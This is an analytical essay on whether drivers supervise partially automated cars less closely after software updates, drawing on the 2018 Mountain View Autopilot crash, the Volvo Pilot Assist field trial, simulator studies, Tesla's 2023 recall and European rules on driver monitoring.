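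Drivers have a harder time than these workers because the game showed the result after every object, whereas a driver gets a clear result only when something goes wrong. If another update follows a few weeks later, the driver may never reach the stage at which the first one helps.

Another limit of compatibility is that it protects people only if they go on trusting the system just where they already did. A driver who sees the car handle the exits well may decide to stop watching at roadworks too, where the old version was unreliable and the new one still is.

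### What the driver knew at Mountain View

Investigators of a fatal crash in California could establish much of what the driver knew, so the crash is a good test of whether supervisors fail because they don't know where the current version makes mistakes.

On 23 March 2018 Walter Huang, a software engineer at Apple, was driving to work on US Highway 101 with Autopilot on. In Mountain View an exit leaves the highway on the left, and a widening triangle of paving, called a gore, separates it from the lane he was in. About six seconds before the crash, the car steered left into the gore. It then stopped detecting the car it had been following and sped up towards its set speed of 75 miles an hour. The car gave no alert, and Huang did not brake or steer before it hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 miles an hour.

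This silent failure had happened before. Huang's family and a friend told the NTSB that Autopilot had steered towards that gore many times. Records from his car show two likely examples during morning commutes, on 27 February and 19 March. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he steered back within two seconds. On 19 March he texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". Palo Alto Online's *New documents show man killed in fiery Tesla crash reported problems* (2020), based on nearly 1,500 pages of investigation documents, also reports that he had complained about Autopilot and the navigation system in the weeks before he died.

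The car received a new software version during a service visit on 12 March, between the two recorded incidents. Two days later, Tesla released another version, which changed how the car processed camera images. Tesla tried 13 times to send it to the car before the crash, but the connection was too poor. The NTSB could not determine whether the changes Tesla made after the crash would have prevented it.

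These dates rule out the simplest explanations based on what Huang knew. He knew about the weakness. The 12 March version did not introduce it, because the car had already steered towards the gore in February. He probably did not believe that this version had fixed it, since the car did the same thing a week later and he told a friend about it. The attempts to send a newer version all failed, though he might conceivably have thought that one had arrived since then.

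Huang seems not to have been paying attention. A game was open on his phone when he crashed, and the phone's data use was consistent with playing it, though the records don't show whether he was holding the phone. The car detected no hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot's limitations and to Huang's distraction and overreliance on the system. It also found that the car's weak checks on whether he was engaged had made it easier for him to be complacent.

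The phone's records show that the game was active during every commute that week, including on the morning of 19 March, when he caught the car's mistake. He may have played on the easier stretches and taken the wheel before the gore, then failed to look up in time on 23 March. Nobody can confirm this, but it would mean that he had been compensating for a weakness he knew well.

Having caught the error before may also make it seem less dangerous. One driver told Mukherjee and colleagues that taking over "wasn't as scary anymore" after doing it a few times. In Dikmen's survey, owners recalled an average trust in Autopilot of 2.8 out of 5 when they first used it and reported 4.0 at the time of the survey. Trust had risen even among those who had experienced a failure. A driver who has corrected the same mistake several times knows the car makes it, but may have become overconfident about catching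 it again.

Huang had much in common with the owners who test each release. He worked in software, belonged to an online group for Model X owners and watched videos about Autopilot in his spare time. His case is a reason not to assume that drivers this interested in their cars will always monitor them.

A driver who knows about a weakness has to take precautions on every pass. The NTSB examined 15 days of records and found two incidents, or roughly one commute in eight. A driver who makes 240 such commutes a year and is ready at the gore on 98 per cent of them will pass it unprepared about five times a year. At the rate in the records, the car would steer into the gore on one of those unprepared passes about once every 19 months.

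If an update made the error ten times rarer and the driver kept taking the same precautions, the driver would face an unguarded failure about once in 16 years. But the car would pass the gore correctly for months at a time, and the driver might reasonably conclude that the problem was gone. A driver who then took no precautions would be unprepared for all the remaining errors, about three a year, which is five times as many unguarded failures as before the update.

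## Whether drivers watch less when the system gets better

So far, it is only a prediction that the commuter will become less careful after an update. To test it, researchers would have to record how closely people supervise a car before and after its software improves. The field trial with the two Volvos came close to this by accident. Reagan and colleagues set out to study how drivers' behaviour changes over four weeks with Pilot Assist, but the dealership updated the cars twice during the trial, so the researchers grouped the drivers by the software they had used.

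### Three groups of drivers

The researchers lent the cars to 29 people in the Boston area for four weeks each and told them to drive as they would in their own car. Group A drove before either update. Group B drove after the June 2017 update, which kept the steering active in places where it used to drop out. Group C drove after both that update and the July 2018 update, which made the reminder to hold the wheel more insistent. The groups also differed in other ways, some of which the researchers had chosen.

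| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Trial dates | Nov 2016 – Jun 2017 | Jun 2017 – Mar 2018 | Jul 2018 – May 2019 |
| Commuting required | 5 days a week, 30 minutes of motorway each way | Same as A | 3 to 4 days a week, 100 motorway miles a week |
| Training stressed | Where the system works and its limits | Same as A | Its benefits |
| Hours of driving analysed | 35.6 | 28.9 | 74.3 |
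| Minutes with Pilot Assist on, per driver | 16 | 18 | 173 |

Cameras filmed the drivers, and analysts marked every moment when a driver was busy with a "visual-manual activity", such as holding or using a phone, working the car's controls or screen, eating, grooming or reaching for things. The analysts kept only driving above 25 miles an hour on motorway-type roads and left out footage that was too dark to read. About 139 hours remained.

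The share of time drivers spend on such activities is only a rough guide to monitoring, since a driver eating a sandwich may still be watching the road. It is still reasonable to measure, because these activities interfere with catching errors. Reagan and colleagues cite an experiment by Schwarz and others in which drivers busy with another task did not recover from an unexpected failure, even though the researchers had told them to stay alert for one.

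The next table gives the percentage of time that drivers were busy in this way.

| | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, Pilot Assist | 5.7 | 18.8 |
| Group A, adaptive cruise control | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Group A, manual driving | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| Group B, Pilot Assist | 7.4 | 24.7 |
| Group B, adaptive cruise control | 14.7 | 16.3 |
| Group B, manual driving | 12.8 | 9.6 |
| Group C, Pilot Assist | 31.8 | 33.7 |
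| Group C, adaptive cruise control | 18.7 | 17.9 |
| Group C, manual driving | 15.2 | 18.7 |

In the first two weeks, drivers in groups A and B did non-driving tasks less with Pilot Assist than when they drove manually, perhaps because they were still watching an unfamiliar system. In the last two weeks, they did these tasks more than three times as much as in the first two, and more than in manual driving. The software did not change while any of these drivers had the car, so the change came from experience, not an update.

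The odds of being busy are the time spent busy divided by the rest of the time. With Pilot Assist on, group B's odds were 4.4 times as high in the second half of the trial as in the first, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.2 to 15.8. Group A's were 3.3 times as high, but the interval runs from 0.96 to 11.2, which just includes 1, or no change.

### Before and after the steering update

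Comparing group A with group B is the fairest way to look for an effect of the better steering. The researchers recruited and trained both groups in the same way. Each had six men and four women, with an average age of about 47, and they spent similar amounts of time on the motorway. They also seem to have been about equally inclined to do other things at the wheel, because they did so for 12.1 and 12.8 per cent of their manual driving time in the first two weeks.

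If better steering made newcomers relax sooner, group B should have been busier than group A while using Pilot Assist from the start. It was, but only by 1.7 percentage points, or about one minute per hour. By the last two weeks the gap had widened to 5.9 points, although the share of busy time had grown by almost exactly the same factor in both groups (3.3). Reagan and colleagues compared each group only with itself on these measures, so they did not test the difference between the groups statistically.

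The better steering also did not lead people to switch the system on more often. Group A's odds of using Pilot Assist or adaptive cruise control were slightly higher than group B's, but the difference was not significant.

The drivers' choice of distractions also doesn't look much like a response to steering. In group A, the share of time with Pilot Assist on that drivers spent manipulating a phone rose from 1.3 to 6.3 per cent, and the share with both hands off the wheel rose from 0.5 to 6.2 per cent. Drivers in group B almost never took both hands off and had stopped manipulating their phones by the last two weeks. Instead they spent 24 per cent of the time on things like eating and grooming, up from 1.1 per cent. Reagan and colleagues suggest that news coverage of efforts to ban handheld phones in Massachusetts may have discouraged drivers from using them. That would explain a switch from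 phones to eating and grooming better than a change in lane centring does.

All of these percentages come from very little driving. Group B's last two weeks include only about 36 minutes with Pilot Assist on, shared among ten people. They were doing something besides driving for about nine of those minutes, or about 26 spells at the average length of 20 seconds. The spells varied enormously in length, so one long spell could have moved the group's result by several percentage points.

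A more basic problem is that the drivers had little chance to learn how well Pilot Assist steered. In the footage that the researchers analysed, the average driver in group A covered about 16 miles with it on, which is hardly enough to begin learning at which exits the steering drops out. A driver in group B with 19 miles could not easily have noticed that the steering was unusually good, let alone responded to it.

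Nobody in group B had driven the old version, so these drivers had no habit of taking over at bad exits that they could drop. The comparison is weak evidence that newcomers to a better system supervise it about as closely as newcomers to a worse one. The case of a commuter who knows the old system well and then gets the new one remains untested.

As a rough calculation, suppose the observed difference is real, and that drivers miss every error that begins while they are busy and catch all the others. In the last two weeks, they would then miss 18.8 per cent of errors with the old steering and 24.7 per cent with the new. Drivers would still miss fewer errors in total with the new version if it made at least 24 per cent fewer errors. Judging by the colleague's test drive, the number of dropouts probably fell by more than that, but the car showed the driver each dropout. Reagan and colleagues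 did not count silent failures, the errors that matter most here, in either version.

### Why group C was distracted from the start

Group C's drivers were busy with other things for about a third of the time they had Pilot Assist on, in both the first and second fortnights. At first sight this seems a striking result for updates, because these drivers had the most refined version and paid the least attention from the beginning.

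The table of groups suggests other explanations. For group C, the researchers changed both recruitment and training, and either change could make drivers more relaxed. They sought people who drove a lot on motorways, where the system works best. People in groups A and B heard mainly about where the system works and what it can't handle, then tried it themselves while a researcher prompted them. People in group C heard about the benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate the system before they drove.

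The amount of use seems the most likely explanation because it fits the timing best. The average driver in group C used Pilot Assist for about two hours in the first fortnight. At that rate, they would have reached the average group A driver's four-week total of 16 minutes in about two days. If people relax according to how many hours they have used a system, group C may have passed through the careful early phase within days, too quickly to show up in a fortnightly average. The trial's journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, also suggests heavy use on suitable roads as a possible reason. Splitting group C's data by hours of use instead of weeks would be a simple way to check.

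A few individuals may also have affected the result. Drivers in group C held a phone for 9 per cent of their driving time, compared with 1.9 per cent in group A and 0.8 per cent in group B, and they spent far more time on hands-free calls. Group C had only nine drivers, so one or two who were always on the phone could account for much of the difference.

The preprint states the software changes "likely influenced" what drivers did. Reagan was more cautious in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), saying of the differences between groups that "we couldn't say for sure they were related to the software changes". The evidence better supports Reagan's statement.

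### Adaptive cruise control on its own

Drivers in the trial could also use adaptive cruise control without the automated steering, so we can compare a less capable system with a more capable one in the same car, with the same people and in the same weeks. The comparison resembles an update that adds automated steering to a car that could previously only control its speed.

Group A's busy time rose only from 7.6 to 9.8 per cent with cruise control but more than tripled with Pilot Assist. In group C, drivers were busy for about 18 per cent of the time with cruise control and about 33 per cent with Pilot Assist. In an earlier analysis of group A, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) also found that drivers handled their phones and let go of the wheel more as they got used to Pilot Assist. With cruise control, they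 did so about as much as in manual driving, or less.

This fits the difference between controlling and monitoring, since a driver who has to steer needs at least one hand to do it and soon notices a lapse in attention.

However, drivers in all three groups ate, groomed and reached for things significantly more with cruise control in the second half of the trial than in the first. By the end, Group B's drivers also did these things more with cruise control than when driving manually.

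IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) also described a second group, ten people who drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control only. They were more likely to look at or pick up a phone with cruise control on, and this tendency grew over time, but they did not text more. The researchers later corrected mistakes in how they had coded the Volvo footage, and dropped the Evoque drivers from the analysis because their footage had not gone through the same checks. No errors had been found in the Evoque footage, so it is still a modest reason to doubt that cruise control is harmless.

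Drivers also chose when to use each system. If they saved Pilot Assist for empty, straight roads and used cruise control in traffic, they would have had more opportunity to do other things, such as eating, with Pilot Assist on, whatever they thought of its steering.

### A day each week without automation

Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, avoided this problem. They lent partially automated cars for six to eight weeks to 30 commuters around Salt Lake City who had never used such a system. On one randomly chosen day each week, the researchers told the commuters not to use the automation. They compared that day with a day of similar weather when the commuters could use it as they liked. Analysts watched the footage with tape over the part of the screen that showed whether the automation was on, so that knowing this could not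 bias them.

The answer depended on which manual driving the researchers used for comparison. People texted more, and did more things unrelated to driving overall, with the automation on than during stretches when they chose to drive by hand. But compared with days when they had to drive by hand, the only statistically significant difference was that they listened to the radio more.

Cooper and colleagues think demanding roads explain this. Drivers switched the automation off in heavy traffic or bad conditions, when they also put their phones down. They would then seem more attentive when driving manually because the roads were harder. The same bias could inflate the difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving in the Volvo trial, because no driver was required to go a day without automation.

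Drivers' choice of when to use Pilot Assist has less bearing on the increase from the first fortnight to the second, since they had chosen to use it in both periods. However, the Salt Lake City study suggests that some of the increase may come from drivers getting used to a borrowed car rather than from growing trust in the automation. Drivers in that study handled their phones more each week, whether or not the automation was on. They had texted very little in the first week, perhaps because the car was unfamiliar or because they were still conscious of the cameras.

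In the Volvo figures, group A's busy time also rose in manual driving, from 12.1 to 16.8 per cent, so settling in could explain part of the increase. Group B's busy time fell from 12.8 to 9.6 per cent in manual driving but more than tripled with Pilot Assist. Settling in cannot easily explain that, although group B's figure is uncertain because it comes from very little driving.

The Salt Lake City study covered far more driving, including 124 hours with the automation on, compared with about 31 in the Volvo trial. But its results don't rule out a decline in attention with partial automation. The cars warned drivers more and more often as the weeks went by, either for not holding the wheel firmly enough or, in one model, for not looking at the road. Drivers were evidently supervising less well in some way, even if the list of side activities did not show it. With only 30 people, a real difference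 may also fail to reach statistical significance.

### Other signs of change over time

Other studies of drivers gaining experience also disagree. *Finding windows of opportunity*, a study of 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot, found that over a month they spent more time doing other things and looking away from the road around the time of the car's attention reminders. But an on-road study by Stapel and others found no substantial difference in attention between manual and partially automated driving.

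That last result appears in Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, which also makes a comparison closer to the question of updates. The researchers interviewed people who had used both of these Tesla systems. Interviewees described becoming complacent with standard Autopilot over time, for example working on a laptop or going 44 miles without looking up. The researchers found no such evidence for FSD Beta.

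This fits the idea that people watch a system less when it rarely goes wrong. Drivers often had to step in when using FSD Beta, whereas Autopilot could run for long stretches of motorway without trouble. If FSD Beta had become as dependable as Autopilot, the same people might have started watching it less too. But the two systems were also used on different roads. City streets give drivers plenty of reasons to look up even when the car makes no mistakes, and an update would not change that. The evidence also comes from interviews, so it is limited to what people remembered and were willing to admit.

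### What takeovers can and cannot show

Records of takeovers come closer to showing whether a driver would catch an error than in-car cameras, which show whether the driver is busy. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 short clips of drivers' takeovers from partial automation on ordinary roads, covering 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models. They then selected 6,206 clips in which the driver was keeping in lane or following another car, and had not taken over to turn, change lanes or stop at a light.

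Drivers began to brake or steer before the system disengaged in 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved either action. Braking or steering is often what makes the system disengage, so this order of events is weak evidence that drivers see trouble coming and compensate.

Wang and Zhou also used how drivers braked after taking over to predict how a person would have handled the seconds before. Drivers were more likely to take over when the automated car was closing in on the vehicle ahead more sharply than a human driver would have. They seem to judge the system partly by how they would have driven themselves.

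This makes it harder to study updates by counting takeovers. Suppose an update makes the car brake earlier and more gently behind a queue, as most people do. Drivers would then have less reason to take over, so they would do it less often even if they were watching just as closely. Fewer takeovers after an update could mean that drivers are less vigilant, that the car drives better, or that it just drives in a more familiar style.

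The clips also show why a late reaction is dangerous. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is how long it would take to hit the car in front if neither vehicle changed speed. In 2,031 takeovers, the gap was still closing when the system disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time to collision was shortest in the five seconds after the driver took over rather than the five seconds before. When drivers braked, it was shortest on average about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged. Safety margins often keep shrinking briefly after the driver has noticed the problem, so a driver who notices slightly later starts with less margin.

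Every clip in the collection contains a takeover, so the collection excludes errors that no driver caught. To estimate the probability that a driver misses an error, researchers need to know the total number of errors, and the simplest way to know that is to cause them on purpose.

### When the system limits disappear

In two driving-simulator studies in Munich, published in *Human Factors* in 2026, each person completed five drives with an automated system and then faced a silent failure. The system never reached a limit in one study, which had 22 people, but did in the other, which had 23.

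Eight of the 22 people who had met no limits came critically close to a collision (about 36 per cent), compared with four of the 23 who had met them (about 17 per cent). Two people in the first group and one in the second crashed.

The difference between the groups is similar to the change the first Volvo update made for the commuter. The update stopped the steering from dropping out at exits, so the commuter no longer got reminders that the system was fallible or practice in steering past the exit.

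The result could easily have been the opposite, because drivers who have received a clear signal at every system limit might conclude that the car will always warn them when they need to take over, and so be unprepared when it doesn't. If that happened in Munich, other effects outweighed it. People who had met limits may have trusted the system less and watched it more, or they may have been better practised at taking over. These explanations would call for different remedies, because drivers can practise taking over without an imperfect car, but distrust is harder to maintain once they no longer have reasons for it.

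The break-even test from the discussion of monitoring applies here too, with a near-collision in place of a missed error. The drivers without limits were about 2.1 times as likely to come critically close, so silent failures would have to fall by about 52 per cent to compensate.

| Silent failures after the limits disappear | Near-collisions per 100 old silent failures | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no fall) | 36 | +109% |
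| 70 | 25 | +46% |
| 48 | 17 | none |
| 20 | 7 | −58% |

An update that removed system limits but no silent failures would therefore roughly double the near-collisions that silent failures cause. Drivers would also no longer have to take over at those limits, which carries risks that the table leaves out. An update that also removed four fifths of the silent failures would be a clear improvement, even with less alert drivers.

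These figures are uncertain. If the limits had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide in nearly one in five such experiments. The factor of 2.1 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.7 to 6, so silent failures might have to become six times rarer to break even, or the drivers without limits could be the safer ones. The crash counts add almost no evidence, since they would have been equal if one person had reacted slightly sooner. Researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference this large.

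The groups also took part months apart, so they are more likely to have differed in something besides the limits. As in the Volvo trial, nobody experienced an update. Each person in Munich knew only one kind of system, whereas a driver whose car no longer reaches its old limits still remembers them. That memory might keep the driver alert for a while, or the driver might conclude from the contrast that the manufacturer has solved the problem.

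## Updates to attention checks, and other ways to keep supervisors watching

A system's visible mistakes remind drivers that it can fail, so an update that removes those mistakes also removes the reminders. Cars with partial automation also use attention checks as reminders, warning drivers who let go of the wheel or look away for too long. These checks are software, so a manufacturer can tighten or loosen them overnight, with or without changing how the car steers.

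### How a car checks its driver

Cars infer the driver's attention from physical signs. Many have a torque sensor, which detects slight turns of the steering wheel. A hand resting still on the wheel exerts no turning force, so an attentive driver may get a warning. A driver reading a phone can avoid the warning by nudging the wheel with a knee.

Other cars have a touch-sensitive wheel or a camera that tracks the driver's eyes. When something hides the eyes, the software can use the direction of the head instead, which the European Commission calls a rough estimate that can mislead. A camera will usually detect a driver using a phone.

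Whichever sensor it uses, the car starts a timer when the driver seems to disengage, and its response becomes harder to ignore as time passes. The original text of UN Regulation No 171, available on EUR-Lex, sets a deadline for each step. The table applies these deadlines to a driver who looks away at 110 kilometres an hour and does not look back at the road.

| Seconds since looking away | What the car must do by then | Distance travelled |
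|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ask the driver to look at the road | 153 m |
| 8 | Repeat the request more intensely, with a sound or vibration | 244 m |
| 13 | Tell the driver to take control immediately | 397 m |
| 18 | Start bringing the car to a safe stop | 550 m |

When a driver lets go of the wheel, the car waits 5 seconds, or up to 10 if it can confirm that they are watching the road, before asking them to hold it again. If the car begins to stop itself more than once because the driver doesn't respond, it must lock the driver out of the system until the car is restarted.

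Five seconds is a long time to let a driver look away from the road. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, cites a 2006 study of everyday driving by Klauer and others in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*. In that study, glances away of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Those drivers were steering for themselves, and a longer glance may be safe in a car that steers itself, but only while the car is steering correctly.

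A limit on single glances can also miss drivers who repeatedly look away briefly. A driver who kept looking away for 4.5 seconds and back for 0.2 seconds would have their eyes off the road 96 per cent of the time without any glance reaching five seconds. The regulation requires manufacturers to have a strategy for repeated short glances but sets no numerical limit. The rating protocol of Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, sets a limit of 10 seconds in total away from the road within any 30. This driver would exceed that limit after about ten seconds, but someone could still spend almost a third of the drive looking elsewhere in short glances.

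### What fourteen new Tesla drivers learned

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Alexandra Mueller and colleagues examined how drivers respond to attention checks as they get used to them. They analysed recordings of 14 people (12 men) who had never used partial automation and who borrowed a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Each had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road.

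Autopilot relied on steering torque to check on drivers because it did not yet use the car's cabin camera. A reminder began silently, with a small picture of hands on a wheel and a flashing blue light on the central screen. A driver could end the reminder by nudging the wheel or turning one of its scroll buttons. If the driver did neither, the car added a tone within 15 seconds. Eventually it sounded a continuous alarm, slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

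Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 reminders, 98 per cent of which ended at the silent stage. Sixteen escalated to a lockout, all among four drivers, one of whom had twelve.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Average length of a silent reminder | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
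| Time to put a hand on the wheel, if both were off | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

The drivers got better at preventing escalation but did not become more attentive in the periods the researchers examined, from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it. Around silent reminders, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the last. The share they spent looking away from the road (not counting glances at the car's display) and the share they spent on activities unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

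The table shows that the reminders got shorter, but drivers whose hands were off the wheel took just as long to put one back. This suggests a narrower conclusion than Mueller and colleagues' claim that people learned to respond more quickly. Drivers probably learned which small movement the sensor would detect. In at least 126 cases, they nudged the wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

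The check made long lapses rarer, and someone who looks up every few seconds is likely to catch more errors than someone who doesn't look up for half a minute. But IIHS, which funded the analysis, points out that short lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them is of little use. Nobody in the study drove without reminders, so it cannot show whether the drivers would have been even less attentive without them. The fall in lockouts depends heavily on one person. The researchers could not tell where the driver was looking during about a third of the silent reminders.

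The borrowed cars also ran twelve versions of Tesla's operating system during the study, and the team did not examine what difference these made. The results therefore show how behaviour changes with experience, but the updates may account for some unknown part of the change.

### A recall to make drivers pay attention

In December 2023 Tesla changed its attention checks on a far larger scale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, had been investigating crashes involving Autopilot. In *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the agency counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to have played a part. Tesla conceded that its controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and recalled about two million cars for a software update, which did not require a visit to a garage.

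NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists the five parts of the remedy:

- Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with one pull of the lever instead of two. With this setting, a driver who accidentally overrode the steering also switched off the cruise control, so the car slowed noticeably.
- The attention check became stricter as the car approached traffic lights or stop signs away from motorways.
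- The car monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week.
- In two models the warnings became larger and moved higher up the screen.

This update changed almost nothing except the safeguards. By January 2026 Tesla had installed it in 98.8 per cent of the recalled cars, based on the totals in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

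It is much less clear whether the remedy worked. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into it after finding 20 crashes of cars that already had it. In nine the car hit something in its path, in six it lost its grip on the road, and in five the driver had unintentionally cancelled the steering while the cruise control stayed on. The remedy addressed that last problem with the optional setting, which owners had to find in a menu and could switch off again, even while driving.

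The twenty crashes don't show whether the update prevented any others. Measuring that requires the number of miles driven on Autopilot with and without the update, and the number of crashes in each group. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage and the number of warnings and suspensions. With these figures, the agency could make a before-and-after comparison covering two million cars, more than any field trial could include.

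Even that comparison would be complicated by other updates that Tesla released around the same time to reduce skidding on wet roads and high-speed collisions in turning lanes. If crashes fell, the car's better driving could be the reason, even if drivers were no more attentive than before.

NHTSA also tested the new software at its research centre. Fortune (2024) reported that investigators could find no difference between the warnings before and after the recall, but in the agency's letter that finding applied only to when the warnings began with the cabin camera covered. The finding is worrying because a driver can cover the camera to evade the check, but we can infer little from it about drivers who leave the camera uncovered. Later updates can also weaken a safeguard, and Tesla had since altered the sensitivity of the closer monitoring after activation.

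### Looser checks in America and tighter ones in Europe

Tesla has since moved in opposite directions on the two continents with its more capable but still partially automated system, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

Tesla has let its American drivers take their hands off the wheel at any speed since 2024, when it began to rely on the cabin camera, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, which summarises reporting by the website Electrek. In November 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders that within a month or two the company would in effect allow drivers to text. A month later he said that whether they could do so with the current version depended on the road situation. Texting at the wheel is illegal in 49 states, and NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain his statement.

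Electrek reports that Tesla relaxed its reminders. Playtech's *Tesla îți cere mâinile pe volan peste 130 km/h în Europa*, a Romanian account of the same reporting, adds that the company improved how the camera detects where the driver is looking. A more accurate check can reasonably warn less often if the warnings it drops are false ones. Neither account includes data on what drivers did afterwards.

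The system was still making serious mistakes at that time. Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, reports that by December 2025 NHTSA was looking into 62 complaints that cars had broken traffic laws, for example by running red lights. Many drivers who had accidents said the car had given no warning. In September 2026 a congressman asked the agency whether Tesla's driver monitoring works (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). The films of 43 sleeping drivers are good evidence that the check can fail badly, but not of how often it fails or whether it has failed more often since Tesla relaxed it.

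The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved the system in April 2026 on stricter terms. According to The Star's *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026), the European version monitors drivers more closely, and Tesla has to check any significant software update with the RDW before releasing it. One Dutch owner called the monitoring "strict, but supple" and said that picking up a phone or wearing a hat that hid his eyes would set off warnings.

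In November 2026 the RDW approved an update that tightens the checks further. The car warns inattentive drivers earlier, and looking away during a manoeuvre can immediately count as a full violation. Drivers must also hold the wheel above 130 kilometres an hour, where the law allows that speed. The RDW tested the new version on a track and on public roads and reported no adverse effects. Such tests can check whether the warnings appear when they should, but they don't measure how owners will behave after six months of using the system.

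The RDW maintains that strict monitoring makes this system safer than other driver assistance. In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, ETSC asked the RDW to publish the evidence. Reuters later alleged that Tesla had overstated its safety data in the application. NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* reports that the RDW denied the data were misleading and stressed that it had also run its own tests.

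The early road record is only weak evidence of safety. Sterling's *Dutch road authority says 40,000 Teslas in the Netherlands using 'self-driving' software* reports the RDW's figure of 24 million kilometres without a serious incident by mid-June. Even if that count is complete, it is compatible with a true rate as high as one serious incident per 8 million kilometres, and fatal crashes in ordinary driving are much rarer than that.

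The international rules may also change. An April 2026 proposal would let cars omit the request to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 kilometres an hour, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement [2] to the 01 series of amendments* (2026). Norway's representative welcomed the accompanying improvements to driver monitoring but feared that hands-off driving would bring assistance too close to full automation, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Allowing hands-off driving in exchange for closer eye monitoring makes sense if the main danger is a driver who isn't looking. It makes less sense if drivers who hold the wheel can correct a sudden swerve sooner, as the simulator study of shared steering suggested.

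### Remedies other than stricter checks

Attention checks target what drivers do with their hands and eyes, while other remedies target what drivers know or how much practice they get.

| Remedy | Closest evidence | Tried with a real update? |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger warnings and suspensions | Tesla's recall, Volvo's 2018 warning update | Yes, but without a clean comparison |
| Contact with system limits, or simulated failures | The Munich simulator studies | No |
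| Regular return to manual control | Laboratory monitoring tasks | No |
| Training | Road trials with trained newcomers | No |
| Release notes about the supervisor's task | Surveys and tests of knowledge | No, only proposed |
| Stricter checks for a time after each update | None | No, only proposed |

The argument for simulated failures is the strongest, because they give people more frequent practice. If the manufacturer added one harmless drill every ten hours, a commuter who drives 250 hours a year would get 25 chances to practise, compared with one real error every two years.

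Drills would also measure each driver's probability of missing an error, which is currently unknown. Suppose the car flags anyone who misses at least four of 25 drills. It would flag about 90% of drivers who miss 25% of errors, but only about 3% of those who miss 5%. The manufacturer could then tighten the checks for the flagged drivers alone.

Realistic drills are hard to make harmless. To imitate a silent failure, the car would have to start steering wrongly on a public road, with a hidden backup ready to correct it. A less realistic drill, such as showing a false symbol on the display, may only teach people to look for false symbols. The Munich studies weakly suggest that even announced problems might help, but they used a simulator, where the system's limits put nobody in danger.

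Returning control to the driver now and then is easier to arrange. In laboratory tasks, people who briefly took a task back from the automation monitored it better afterwards. The Salt Lake City commuters accepted one manual day a week, so the schedule is practical, but their phone use still grew. Cooper and colleagues were not testing manual days as a remedy and had no comparison group without them, so it is unclear whether phone use would otherwise have grown more. Manual driving also maintains steering skill, but noticing when automation steers badly is a different skill.

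The evidence on training is mostly discouraging. The 14 Tesla drivers had 90 minutes of training, probably more than most buyers get, and still learned to work around the reminders within weeks. Two groups in the Volvo trial were told about the system's limits before they started, and by the second fortnight both were much more distracted. Nobody compared these drivers with untrained ones, so the results don't show that training is useless. Even if training doesn't make people watch, it may help those who are watching to recognise an error and respond well.

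Manufacturers could improve release notes at almost no cost. The UN regulation requires them to explain a system's capabilities, its limits and the driver's responsibilities free of charge and in plain language, but its list of required topics does not include what has changed since the last version. A typical note for the commuter's update might read "improved lane centring". In a note about the supervisor's task, the manufacturer would explain that the car now keeps steering at exits with a missing line, will no longer signal there, and might follow the wrong line, so the driver should keep both hands on the wheel.

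Such a note could backfire, because announcing an improvement also gives drivers a reason to relax. Kim's Iowa studies found that trying a new feature can raise confidence without improving understanding, and reading about one might do the same. A manufacturer could easily test this by sending two versions of the note to different owners and comparing how they watch the road.

The remaining proposal is to make attention checks stricter for a time after every capability update. Part of Tesla's recall did something similar on a small scale, increasing monitoring just after the driver switched Autopilot on. It is hard to decide how long the stricter period should last. If people treat an updated car as the first two Volvo groups treated a borrowed one, two weeks of strict checks would cover the time when drivers are watching anyway and end just as they stop watching. Some owners who test each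 release also say they watch most closely at the beginning.

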